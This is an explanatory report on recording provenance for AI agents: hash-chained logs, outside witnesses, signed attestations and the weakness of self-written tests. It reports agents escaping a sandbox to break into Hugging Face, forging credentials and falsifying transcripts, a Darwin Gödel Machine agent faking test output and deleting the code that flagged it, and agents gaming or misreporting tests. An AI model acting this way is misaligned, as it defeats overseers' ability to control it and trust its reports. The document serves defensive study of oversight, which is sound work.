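Keeping a record of origin takes effort, which would be easier to justify if the record also helped agents find things. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,000 questions about recorded agent runs. A search system could return up to 2,048 tokens and succeeded if they contained every passage needed for the answer.

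Splitting each run into fixed windows of 512 tokens gave a success rate of 53.7%. Splitting it at the boundaries of tool inputs and outputs, so that each piece had one source, raised the rate to 72.8%. Some of the gain came from searching less text, because the second method left out the agent's messages and reasoning, which contained none of the test's answers. Still, smaller windows closed only part of the gap.

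The next test added links between the pieces, for example from a tool's output to a later call that reused the same file path. This raised success to 77.3%. The gain was 11.8 points for questions that needed several separate facts and 4.0 points for questions that connected one event to another. For questions about a single fact it was 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Better retrieval may lead to better answers, but the evidence for this is weaker. On 315 of the harder questions, accuracy rose from 71.8% with fixed windows to 77.8% with source-based pieces and links. The 95% confidence interval for this gain runs from 0 to 12.1 points. The study found that knowing which tool call a passage came from helps a search, but it did not test whether an origin label such as "external suggestion" also helps.

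### Messages between agents

A label can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the example of an Indian government office that handles citizens' complaints with three agents. An attachment to one complaint contains an instruction to refund 5,000 rupees. The second agent receives this instruction in a summary and cannot tell whether it came from the attachment or from the official in charge.

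One proposal is for every message to carry a provenance header with four fields: the agent that originated it, the type of source the instruction came from, the number of handoffs so far, and a token for the authority that the sender passed on. The software would copy the header whenever an agent summarised the message, so an instruction from an attachment would still have the label "retrieved content" three handoffs later.

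In the sample record, the second agent asks the third to issue the refund. An agent can only delegate rights that it has, and the second agent never had the right to make payments, so the software does not pass that right on. This limit stops the payment, and an investigator can see from the source field why an agent asked for it.

Darapaneni and colleagues also calculate how the risk grows with the length of the chain. If each handoff has an 8% chance of exceeding the original authority, at least one handoff in a chain of eight will exceed it in 1 − 0.92⁸ = 48.7% of tasks. Checks that catch 95% of these cases reduce the figure to 3.2%. The inputs are invented, and the formula treats the handoffs as independent even though one malicious attachment can affect the whole chain, so the real risk could be quite different.

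Neither of the two common agent protocols carries such a header as standard. MCP connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in 2025, connects agents to each other. An MCP tool can come with notes about its behaviour, but a March post from the project, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains that these are only hints and that the receiving software should distrust them by default. A proposal for trust and sensitivity labels was still a draft then. It includes a form of the inheritance rule, under which a session's sensitivity can rise but never fall.

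Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional extension to A2A that returns a trace of the tools and agents involved in a response. Each agent's trace is nested inside the trace of the agent that called it. This preserves the log of calls across a handoff, but not the source of each claim.

*What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes how the data company Eon connected its own agents through A2A and found that it needed more than the basic protocol. One agent would report that tasks had succeeded 41,203 times last week, and the coordinating agent would repeat this as fact. Nobody could see which tables the number came from, how recent they were or what counted as success. Eon's engineers wrote an extension that sends these details with the answer. The coordinating agent now qualifies its answer according to the least up-to-date source, which applies the inheritance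 rule to freshness.

The receiving software silently drops any extra details that arrive in a form it can't read, and still displays the answer. This keeps the assistant working when two teams update their agents at different times, but it would be safer to mark the answer's origin as "unknown". Eon had a similar problem with errors. When a remote agent failed, the coordinating agent sometimes received no text and answered from whatever it already had, without detecting the failure. Eon's software now turns every error into a message that the model can read.

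### When a source changes

Suppose the maintainers learn in May that the web page was wrong. If the labels have survived, the maintainers can follow the links forward from the page to the summary, the memory and every file that an agent changed because of it. Salas calls the record that makes this possible *change provenance*. It identifies the decisions, tasks, evidence of completion and earlier verdicts that depend on a rule or fact that someone has since replaced.

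Salas built a system called MATRIX that keeps such a record. When a rule changes, MATRIX follows the links from the old version, marks everything that depended on it as out of date, and reissues only that work. In one test, an agent had completed six tasks for approving a new supplier when a privacy rule changed, affecting the evidence needed for one of them. Without a record of dependencies, the safe course was to repeat all six. Over three runs, that meant repeating 18 tasks, while MATRIX repeated 3. Both methods ended with everything up to date.

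The saving was sixfold because only one task in six in the test depended on the rule. If all six had depended on it, MATRIX would have saved nothing. The test also supplied notice of the change and used dependencies that someone had declared in advance. A missing dependency would have left an outdated task in place. A full rerun would have caught that task, so it is safer, though slower, when the declared dependencies are incomplete.

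MATRIX also keeps *decision provenance*, a record of which rules and facts governed a decision. Salas tested this by comparing MATRIX with a model that only retrieved documents and cited them. That model chose the expected action in all 15 runs, but in 6 of them it cited a document that did not govern the case, such as an exception for a different kind of tool. A version of MATRIX that stepped in when the model flagged a question of scope made no such errors, while a version that always stepped in made 2 such errors. Checking only the actions would not have revealed these differences.

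A third part, *execution provenance*, links each task to evidence that it is finished. In the supplier test, one document was missing. An agent without this check still declared its work complete in all three runs, while MATRIX kept the task open.

Another of its checks used a rule Salas had written for deciding whether a case file contained all the sources a decision needed. The rule worked on files from the original test. On 30 new files that separate AI agents had prepared, it correctly blocked all 23 incomplete ones but also blocked all 7 complete ones. These errors came from the rule itself, which the software applied exactly as written.

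## Making the log hard to alter and checking that it is complete

Anyone who can edit a log can change where a proposal seems to have come from. In the shop, deleting one line about a web page could make a copied number look like the agent's own estimate from the error log. An outside attacker, an employee who approved a bad change, or the company that sold the agent might want to do this.

### The hash chain

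A hash function turns any text into a short code, often called a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and there is no publicly known practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

A hash chain uses fingerprints to tie each log entry to everything before it. The software computes each new fingerprint from the previous fingerprint and the new entry:

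fingerprint(n) = H(fingerprint(n − 1) ‖ entry(n))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two texts end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros.

The table shows a chain of five entries with invented four-character fingerprints. An employee later changes entry 2 to "Agent opens the settings file".

| Entry | Original text | Stored fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
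|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:02 Agent opens the error log | a41c | a41c |
| 2 | 9:03 Agent opens a web page about time limits | 7e09 | d350 |
| 3 | 9:05 Agent proposes 90 seconds | 1bf6 | 88c2 |
| 4 | 9:40 Maintainer accepts the proposal | c9d2 | 05ae |
| 5 | 9:41 Agent edits the settings file | 62b7 | f713 |

To check the log, a maintainer recomputes the fingerprints from the top. Entry 1 matches. Entry 2 now gives d350, but the log has 7e09, so the check fails there. If the employee also replaces 7e09 with d350, the check fails at entry 3 instead, because the software used 7e09 to compute 1bf6. To hide the edit, the employee has to replace all four fingerprints from entry 2 onwards.

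Anyone with access to the whole file can change an entry and recompute the hashes after it in a fraction of a second, because the hash function is public and needs no secret key. The chain alone therefore catches accidental damage and careless edits, but not an edit by someone who also recomputes the hashes.

Brian Kuan's halo-record, an open-source Python package, writes such a chain for AI agents. It adds a line for each tool call, model call, data access and approval, and anyone can check the result without an account or the vendor's permission. A company that holds its own chain could delete an embarrassing day's records and recompute the rest, so the chain doesn't prove that the company kept all of them, as Help Net Security's *Halo-record* points out. *Halo-record* also claims that such a chain proves nobody altered or reordered the records, but the company could hide an altered entry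 in the same way, so the chain alone doesn't prove to outsiders that the records are unaltered.

### The outside witness

The remedy is a witness outside the operator's control who periodically stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. Suppose the witness stores "5 entries, 62b7" at 10:00. If the employee rewrites entry 2 at 11:00, the fifth fingerprint becomes f713, which doesn't match the stored one. If the employee deletes the last two entries, the remaining three still form a valid chain, but the witness's count shows that two are missing. The witness doesn't need to see the entries, so the shop can use an outsider without revealing customers' data.

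The protection starts only when the witness stores the numbers. With hourly visits, someone could rewrite entries up to an hour old without leaving a mismatch. The witness also has to be independent of the people whose log it protects. As Help Net Security points out, a company can't prove anything to its customers with a witness it runs itself. This argument is correct, though Kuan has a commercial interest in it because he hopes to fund halo-record by selling a witness service.

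Even a perfect witness can't show that the software wrote an entry for every event. If the agent opened the web page by a route that the recorder doesn't cover, the log would have four entries in a valid chain, and the witness would confirm all four. The witness also can't show that an entry is true. If the agent writes its own log and falsely records that it read the error log, the chain will preserve the false entry.

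### Where to put the recorder

Whether the entries are true and complete depends mostly on which program writes them and what that program can see.

| Place | What it records well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's program | Prompts, model responses and what triggered each step | Actions by routes that the programmer did not cover; an agent that can change the program can also change the recorder |
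| In the tool layer, between the agent and its tools | Every call that passes through, with its inputs and outputs | Steps that involve no tool; connections that bypass the layer; side effects inside a tool |
| Outside the agent's reach, for example on the systems it acts on | Requests received and files changed | Why the agent acted, and often which agent it was |

Halo-record normally sits inside the agent, though it can also import records from gateways in the tool layer. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that instead builds the whole agent around its log. Every tool call, model response and change of rules is an event in this log, which the software only adds to. Each event names the program or person that produced it and, where there is one, the earlier event that caused it. In a demonstration where the agent researched three companies, the log had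 671 events, and a reader could trace a claim about revenue back to the model call that produced it.

ActiveGraph can also check a log by replaying it. In strict mode, it reruns the steps using the recorded model responses instead of new calls, and stops at the first event that differs from the log. This would reveal an event missing from the log if the rerun produced it. The replay can't show that the model really gave the recorded responses, because it reuses them without checking them. ActiveGraph also can't prevent a step from accessing files or websites without logging it, and detects this only if the replay then differs from the log.

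In K-Dense BYOK, a free research assistant for scientists, the surrounding application keeps the log. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) argue in *K-Dense BYOK* that a log the agent could write would not be evidence about the agent. Their agent can write files and run commands, but it has no tool for writing to the log. The application monitors each action and records the tool, its inputs, the time, the model, and a fingerprint of every file the action read or wrote.

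Commands are harder to record than file edits, because a script can change ten files without naming any of them in the command. The application therefore compares the folder before and after each command. It labels the links it finds between commands and files "observed", which corresponds to an instrumented label. If a neighbouring step could have made the change, the application downgrades the link to "inferred". If the only evidence for a link is a statement in the model's output, the application labels it "declared" and never upgrades it.

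The recorder compares at most 20,000 files at a time and doesn't fingerprint files above 512 megabytes. When it reaches either limit, it marks the step, so a reader can tell whether no files changed or some files weren't checked. When a specialist agent does part of the work, the application fingerprints the files only when it collects them. If a fingerprint still matches later, the file has not changed since collection, but someone could have changed it before then.

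The agent separately keeps a laboratory notebook of its hypotheses, observations and decisions. It corrects an entry by adding a new one, and the old entry stays visible with a line through it. The application tracks the files that the notebook cites, so it can warn a reader that a figure has changed since the agent described it. This would help the shop's maintainers if an agent cited a monitoring chart and later redrew it.

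The agent may still be able to alter the log, which is a text file in the project folder on the same computer where the agent runs commands. The agent has no tool for the log, but an ordinary command can change a text file unless something blocks it. Keeping the log on another machine would protect it better. Brueckner and colleagues compared their system with two commercial ones on 20 research tasks, but they scored the files that each system delivered, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate the log is.

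No single place is enough for recording, so it makes sense to record in two and compare. If the tool layer counted 412 calls and the agent's own log has 409, three are missing from the log. The comparison works best when the recorders fail for different reasons, since two recorders in the same program may stop together. Different record formats make the comparison harder, and Brueckner and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no shared scheme for what a record of an agent's run should contain.

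### Signed statements about software

A digital signature shows who vouches for a record. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. Someone without the secret key could change the text and recompute a plain fingerprint, but could not produce a valid signature for the changed text.

Software developers already sign statements about how they build programs. In-toto provides a format for these statements, called attestations, which identify a file by its fingerprint. SLSA specifies what a statement about a build should identify, such as the source code used and the system that built the program. Sigstore ties a signature to an identity, such as a developer's email account, and enters it in a public log, which provides an independent record. With these tools, the shop's build server could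 sign a statement that today's version of the shop came from a particular commit, and anyone who received the program could check the statement.

The TODO Group, a network of companies' open-source offices, notes that these tools may not record whether AI wrote the code, which model and instructions it used, or how closely a person reviewed the result. OpenFab, an experimental project presented to the group, adds this information. It turns a request into a specification with automatic checks, has the code written, runs the checks and signs a statement if they pass. The statement can include people's approvals, and it stays with the code when the code moves to another host. Rerunning the model is a poor substitute for this record because the same prompt may produce different code.

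A signature shows who signed a statement, but the statement can still be false. If OpenFab's software signed a statement that the 90 seconds came from the error log, based only on the agent's word, the signed label would still be a declared label. The agent also must not have access to the secret key, or it could sign any statement itself.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The later investigations were a hard test of record-keeping because the evidence was spread across several companies' systems and some of the agents were trying to falsify it.

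Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone had linked the attack to OpenAI. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events, and AI analysis turned them into a timeline in hours instead of days. But these records did not show which model was behind the attack.

Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Investigators had retrieved some of the agent's logs from an outside server it used as a base, and matched them with Hugging Face's own logs. The 17,600 includes only the actions they recovered, so the real total may be higher.

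SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes how an outside security firm's monitoring found two public repositories where the agent had stored working files. The firm listed 544 objects and retrieved 510, so it knew it was missing 34. Hugging Face has given no comparable total for the agent's actions.

The log entries were hard for investigators to read because there were so many and much of their content was encoded. Reading all 17,600 actions at one a minute would take about twelve days without a break. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a plain search of the logs found only 25% of the passwords and other secrets that investigators recovered after working out the encoding.

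#### Linking two companies' records

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains how OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered that they were investigating the same event. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to one of its own test runs, but it saw no sign of a connection to Hugging Face. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an account on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

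Two separately kept sets of records agreed on the credentials, the server and the account, which would be very unlikely if the events were unrelated. Neither company could have established the link from its own log alone. The same applies to the number of attackers. Hugging Face's summary refers to "the agent", but OpenAI's records later showed that about 700 agents took part.

#### Checking that the transcripts were complete

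That figure comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, used the agents' transcripts, which included their reasoning and tool calls, and the contents of an unauthorised message board that the agents had improvised on an OpenAI server. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on that board.

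OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later estimated that these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. A second, larger set, chosen with a simple search for any agent that had used the board, brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators learned only from this larger set that agents had falsified some of their transcripts.

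To measure what was still missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and had an AI agent look for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93. For 6 more, it found which agent wrote the message but not the action, usually because the transcript ended early or a reset had erased part of it. It could not trace the remaining message. Allowing only for sampling error, between about 86% and 97% of all messages on the board would have an exact match. The investigators estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

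A software team could run the same test on its own logs. It would take a random sample of events from a second record, kept by a different system, and search the log for each one. The test can't detect events absent from both records, such as the agents' communication in other places, which the investigators believe was a small minority of the traffic.

#### False entries

Many of the agents had cheated on their tasks and wanted to hide it, because they wrongly believed an automated grader would read their transcripts. Some edited the log files in their own workspaces, but this did not affect the transcripts, which a separate mechanism recorded outside the agents' reach. The investigators found no successful edit to an earlier transcript entry, but they could not rule one out.

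Some agents instead interfered with how their tool calls ran, so that the transcript recorded a false command or result. Wijk and colleagues found such entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests, but they could have missed subtler ones. A hash chain would not have helped, because the entries were already false when they were written. A record from the system where the command was supposed to run might have exposed them. The agents also obtained a server's signing key and forged administrator credentials that the server accepted, so a valid signature there was no longer evidence of who had issued a credential.

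The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so investigators had to estimate it. This makes it harder to use timing to rule out sources. Recording a time for every entry would have taken almost no effort.

There were so many records that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on. The analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that these agents were dishonest. The investigators' conclusions about individual agents in the incident are therefore mostly inferred labels, some of which no person has checked against the full transcript.

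#### Records that did not reach the right people

OpenAI had relevant records well before the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand its significance. Rebuilding the affected server then cleared that board, but according to the technical report, OpenAI had first preserved the old server's storage. A team that repairs a system without first preserving its storage may destroy the only record of what went wrong.

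An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine suggests an exercise for finding such gaps early. A team picks one important action that an agent took last week and tries to explain it using only existing records. The team should be able to show which agent acted, what it had permission to do, why the system allowed the action and what material influenced it. The shop could start with the change to 90 seconds.

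### What the law requires, and what a log should leave out

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to these dates.

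Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires the logs of high-risk AI systems to cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation in use. Other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 12 doesn't require a hash chain, an outside witness or a test of completeness, so a company can have the required log and still be unable to prove to an outsider that nobody has changed it. The shop's coding agent would probably not count as high-risk.

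A full log is also a privacy risk. The shop's log would contain customers' names and addresses, and perhaps passwords that an agent found in a settings file. Hugging Face's attack logs contained credentials. The company analysed the logs with a model on its own computers after commercial models' safeguards blocked the material, and this also kept the credentials in-house.

Halo-record stores a fingerprint of each value and a summary instead of the raw inputs. It removes from the summary anything that looks like a common type of secret or personal data. This reduces the risk of exposing sensitive data, but pattern matching will miss a password in an unusual format. A fingerprint can also reveal a value that is easy to guess. For example, a payment card's expiry date has only about 120 possible values over ten years, so anyone can compute all 120 fingerprints and compare them with the stored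 one.

Leaving out the content also makes investigations harder. Investigators can use a fingerprint to check whether the agent sent a particular value, but not to find a value they don't already know. Hugging Face's investigators had to decode the content itself to find most of the secrets.

Deletion is a further problem. If a customer has a right to have their data erased, removing it from a chained entry breaks the chain. The shop can avoid this by keeping the content in a separate store and putting only a fingerprint in the log:

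stored fingerprint = H(random value ‖ content)

The random value is long, secret and different for each entry, so nobody can find the content by guessing. To erase the data, the shop deletes the content and the random value. The chain remains valid and the log still shows when the event happened, but later investigators cannot read the customer's data.

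## Judging a test by who wrote it

An unaltered log can show that a test passed at 9:07, but how much the pass is worth depends partly on where the test came from. Suppose the shop's software tries each payment up to three times, and the time limit applies to each attempt. The coding agent wrongly assumes that the limit covers all the attempts together. It raises the limit to 90 seconds and writes a test that checks that an 80-second payment goes through. The test passes, but a customer whose payment is stuck may now wait four and a half minutes. A colleague who had read only the maintainers' rule that nobody should wait more than two minutes would have written a test that failed.

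### How much a pass is worth

Suppose that 30 of every 100 proposals are wrong and that no test ever fails a right one. An independent test catches 80% of the wrong proposals, so 24 fail and 6 pass. Along with the 70 right proposals, 76 pass in total, and 8% of these are wrong. A test by the proposal's own author, who has the same misunderstanding, catches only 20% of the wrong proposals. Then 24 wrong proposals pass along with the 70 right ones, and 26% of those that pass are wrong. In general, if a share w of proposals is wrong and the test catches a share c of those:

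share wrong after a pass = w(1 − c) / (w(1 − c) + 1 − w)

More tests based on the same misunderstanding don't help. If ten tests all miss the same 24 wrong proposals, 26% of the proposals that pass are still wrong. If ten tests each catch 20% of the wrong proposals independently, only about 3 get through (30 × 0.8¹⁰), and 4% of the proposals that pass are wrong.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a common-mode failure in which code and tests based on the same misreading are wrong on the same inputs. A second agent helps only if it doesn't pick up the misreading, for instance from the first agent's code or explanations. Two agents running on the same model may also make the same mistake independently, because they share training data.

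### Tests that agree with faulty code

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how well a model's tests detect faults in code the same model wrote. They collected faulty programs from five models and asked each model for tests. A test detected a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults. Tests written in a new conversation, where the model saw only the task description, detected 25%.

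Both sets of tests ran about 95% to 99% of the programs' lines, so coverage doesn't explain the gap. The number of tests doesn't explain it either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests under one method that showed it the code, but they detected fewer faults than tests written from the description alone.

The same model wrote the tests in both cases, so the difference came from seeing the faulty code. Even the better detection rate, 25%, is far below the 80% in the invented example, partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to detect. At that rate, 24% of the proposals that passed would be wrong, compared with 27% at the lower rate of 14%. Hiding the code from the test's author is worthwhile, but it helps much less than having an author who understands the task correctly.

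Newer agents have a similar problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents sequences of 20 requests drawn from real open-source projects and checked the results with hidden tests from the projects' developers. For 59% of the requests that the agents got wrong, their own checks had passed. In a separate sample of 600 submissions from five models, the last test run had passed for 78% of the wrong submissions and 73% of the right ones. This comparison leaves out mistakes that the agents found and fixed before submitting, so it understates the value of their tests. But once an agent has submitted its work, a passing last run hardly helps a reviewer tell whether the work is correct.

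Self-written tests also reject correct code. When four models wrote tests from the description alone, the developers' correct version passed only 30% to 56% of the test suites. An agent may then damage good code to make it pass a bad test, a risk that *TDD-Agent* (2026) discusses. In that study, most failures involved code that passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's tests.

*VerifierBench* (2026) shows how an author can miss such an error. Agents wrote programs to check other agents' solutions, and some of these checkers imposed restrictions that the task did not require. For eight of the 16 checkers in one analysis, the agents had tried only solutions that already met the unjustified restriction, so more trials of that kind would not have revealed it.

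### What to record about a test

A test needs its own record, separate from the record of the change it checks. The table shows one for the agent's 80-second test.

| Field | Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Coding agent, which also wrote the change | The test may contain the same misunderstanding |
| Time of writing | After the change, with the new code in view | The code may have influenced what the test expects |
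| Later edits | 9:20: the agent removed a check on total waiting time | The pass may come from a weaker test |
| Who ran it | The shop's build server, on proposal 12, version 1 | A pass on another version doesn't count |
| Raw output | Stored copy, with fingerprints of the code and the test | A reviewer can check the reported result |

The record should include every edit, because agents often change tests for good reasons as well as bad ones. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps and removed 101 assertions, the lines that specify a test's expected result. The task required new tests, so most of this editing was normal. The study found no case in which the changed project passed while its original tests failed. Software can make the same comparison by keeping the old tests and running them on the new code, and it can flag removed assertions and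 commands to skip a test. An agent may also replace a test entirely, as one OpenAI agent did with a monitoring test.

The record should also distinguish a result that software captured directly from one that the model reported. A result is instrumented if the build server runs the test and stores its output, and declared if the agent writes "all tests pass". *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) similarly counts a test run or an inspection of the finished file as verification, but not a statement that the work looks correct.

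*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten fixes that agents in a working system had reported. Four failed a mechanical search for the named code and the place that called it. The most common problem was a wrong location in the agent's report, so some of these fixes may exist elsewhere. Ten cases are too few to estimate how often agents' reports are wrong.

### The test run that never happened

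The Darwin Gödel Machine is a research system in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the system tests the new versions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that this raised its score from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks from real projects.

The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tended to write out a tool call and its result as plain text, without calling the tool, when the context was very long. In one example, it wrote a command to run tests, an "OK" for six tests and a total time of 0.001 seconds, but no test had run. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' own account, such logs became part of the agent's context, and the agent later wrongly treated its changes as having passed all the tests. The paper's case study shows the fake log but doesn't describe this later step. A separate log of tool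 calls would have had no entry for the run.

The researchers then asked the system to solve the problem. The agent's software added markers to its records of real tool calls, so a marker in the model's own text would show that it had faked a tool call. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with real improvements, such as deleting fake tool results from the output. Another was told to leave the markers alone, but it removed the code that logged them and got a perfect score after only two rounds of changes. The model could still fake tool use, but the detector no longer flagged it.

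The researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, because agents that could see them cheated more often. But the code that wrote the markers was in the agent's own program, which it could edit. The researchers discovered the removal because the system kept a record of every change.

### The Self-Healing Harness

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, describe a system that keeps the evaluation out of the agent's reach. The agent may propose rules for its own future behaviour, but it has no tool for editing the evaluator, the program that accepts or rejects rules, the stored cases, or the record of accepted rules. The process has four steps:

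1. After each turn, an evaluator scores the agent's work and looks for stalled progress or falling scores.
2. If it finds a problem, the software posts a notice in a separate workspace.
3. The agent reads the notice and writes a rule, which takes effect provisionally.
4. The software replays up to three earlier failures and up to two protected cases, in which something had worked. It keeps the rule if the target score rises by at least 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in at least one failure, and no score in any replayed case falls by 0.05 or more.

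If replay is impossible, the software checks whether the failure becomes rarer in the next three sessions. This test is weaker because it has no protected cases.

Tayebati and colleagues compared agents with and without the harness in 16 pairs of runs, using four models. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the harness accepted 1,244. It rejected 383 because of replay, and 211 of those (55%) had fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged something that previously worked. All 211 would have passed if the agents had tested only the failures they were trying to fix. In the shop, a rule to raise any limit that a call exceeds might let some payments go through but leave customers waiting for a broken search page.

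The harness had at most two protected cases per round, so it probably missed other damage. On one benchmark where it couldn't replay any cases, it rejected no rules.

Average task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, although the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in only two. The larger of those two gains was from 0.669 to 0.701. Sixteen gains out of 16 would be unlikely by chance, but the researchers did not test a version that accepted every rule, so it is unclear whether the acceptance test caused the gains.

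Rules that pass individually can also do harm together. In one run, the harness's effect on the score fell from +0.017 to −0.016 as the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The harness also cost 1.72 times as much as the plain agent and took about 1.7 to 7 times as long. Its design assumes that the agent isn't trying to get around it.

The reported scores came from the benchmarks' own graders, not from the evaluator that guided the changes. This separation matters because reusing the same cases to develop, select and report changes can make adaptation to a test look like general progress, as *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) warns. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) says that developers who revise an evaluator using outputs it previously selected may also reinforce its blind spots.

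### Model judges and their own families

The harness partly uses language models as judges, which is common when work has no simple pass or fail. A judge may favour text from its own model or from related models. This bias is hard to measure because, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes, a judge may prefer its own family's answers when they really are better.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how different AI judges rank the same medical answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the other judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were mostly responding to something in the answers.

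The evidence on related models is mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges of images and text and found a preference in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and LLaMA judges slightly favoured their own families, while a Qwen judge was slightly harsher on its own. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no effect after adjusting for question difficulty and answer quality. It makes sense to record the judge's exact model and to use a judge from another family when that adds little expense, but a shared family is not enough reason to dismiss a verdict.

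For code, favouritism may not be the main problem. Cuadron and Gupta had models review finished code without knowing who wrote it. The ranges below are for three GPT models.

| Author of the code | Wrong code accepted | Correct code accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewing model | 68–82% | 66–86% |
| Other models | 37–52% | 39–55% |

The GPT models were much more lenient with their own code, but they accepted wrong and correct code at similar rates regardless of who wrote it. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted 77% of wrong code and 92% of correct code. In the invented example, its approval would lower the share of wrong proposals from 30% to 26%, about as much as passing the author's own test would.

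*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that reviewers need an external specification, because otherwise they can only compare the code with itself. In the shop, the maintainers' two-minute rule would serve as that specification.

### When self-written tests add evidence

Self-written tests are still useful. An agent can write many of them quickly and run them after every edit, whereas a maintainer may have time to write only two or three. They can cover nearly every line of a small program, and they catch crashes and slips that don't come from a misunderstanding.

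Tests that a model writes can also protect finished work from later changes. In one case that Cuadron and Gupta describe, GPT-5.6 correctly added three ways to register a command. It received the next request in a new conversation, decided there was no earlier behaviour to preserve, and broke two of the three. All 41 application tests it could see passed. Saved tests of the first request's behaviour would have revealed the damage.

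A self-written test is stronger evidence under these conditions:

- The agent writes it from the request, in a new conversation, before anyone writes the code.
- The expected result comes from outside the agent, such as a measurement or the maintainers' rule, and the record names that source.
- The test fails on the old code and passes on the new code. This shows that the test responds to the change, but not that the change is right. The agent's 80-second test would meet this condition.
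- The test fails when someone deliberately breaks the new code.
- Software outside the agent's control runs the test and stores the output.

Even a little outside information helps agents. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed, and allowed one repair after each failed request, agents completed 59% of sequences on average, up from 51%. The verdicts came from hidden tests, which most teams don't have. The shop's maintainers could leave most tests to the agent and write one themselves for the result that matters most to customers, such as how long a stuck payment can keep them waiting.

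## Approving a change and proving that it was approved

A change that passes every test is still a proposal until someone with the authority to accept it does. The shop's maintainers may like the 90-second limit but decide to wait until after Christmas, or to allow it for only one payment company. Months later, a colleague should be able to find out exactly what they decided without relying on the agent's account.

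### From candidate to approved revision

Zhou and colleagues describe acceptance as a gate in front of an agent's persistent state, meaning whatever carries over to later work, such as memories, instructions and the software around the model:

new state = Apply(old state, change), if Gate(change; validation, provenance and authority, scope) = 1

new state = old state, otherwise

Because of the "otherwise" line, an unanswered request leaves everything as it was, so silence never counts as consent. According to Zhou and colleagues, products often run several of the gate's decisions together. In the shop, the full sequence would look like this:

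1. The agent puts forward a candidate, proposal 12, which has no effect yet.
2. The build server validates it. The tests should cover more than the case that prompted the change.
3. A maintainer checks its provenance and authority, meaning where the number and the claim came from and who may accept the change.
4. The maintainer sets the permitted scope, such as payment calls but not database calls.
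5. Software commits the change by applying exactly the approved version.
6. Software monitors the result and records which version handled each payment, so that the maintainers can link later failures to it.
7. If necessary, the maintainers roll the change back, along with anything that depends on it.

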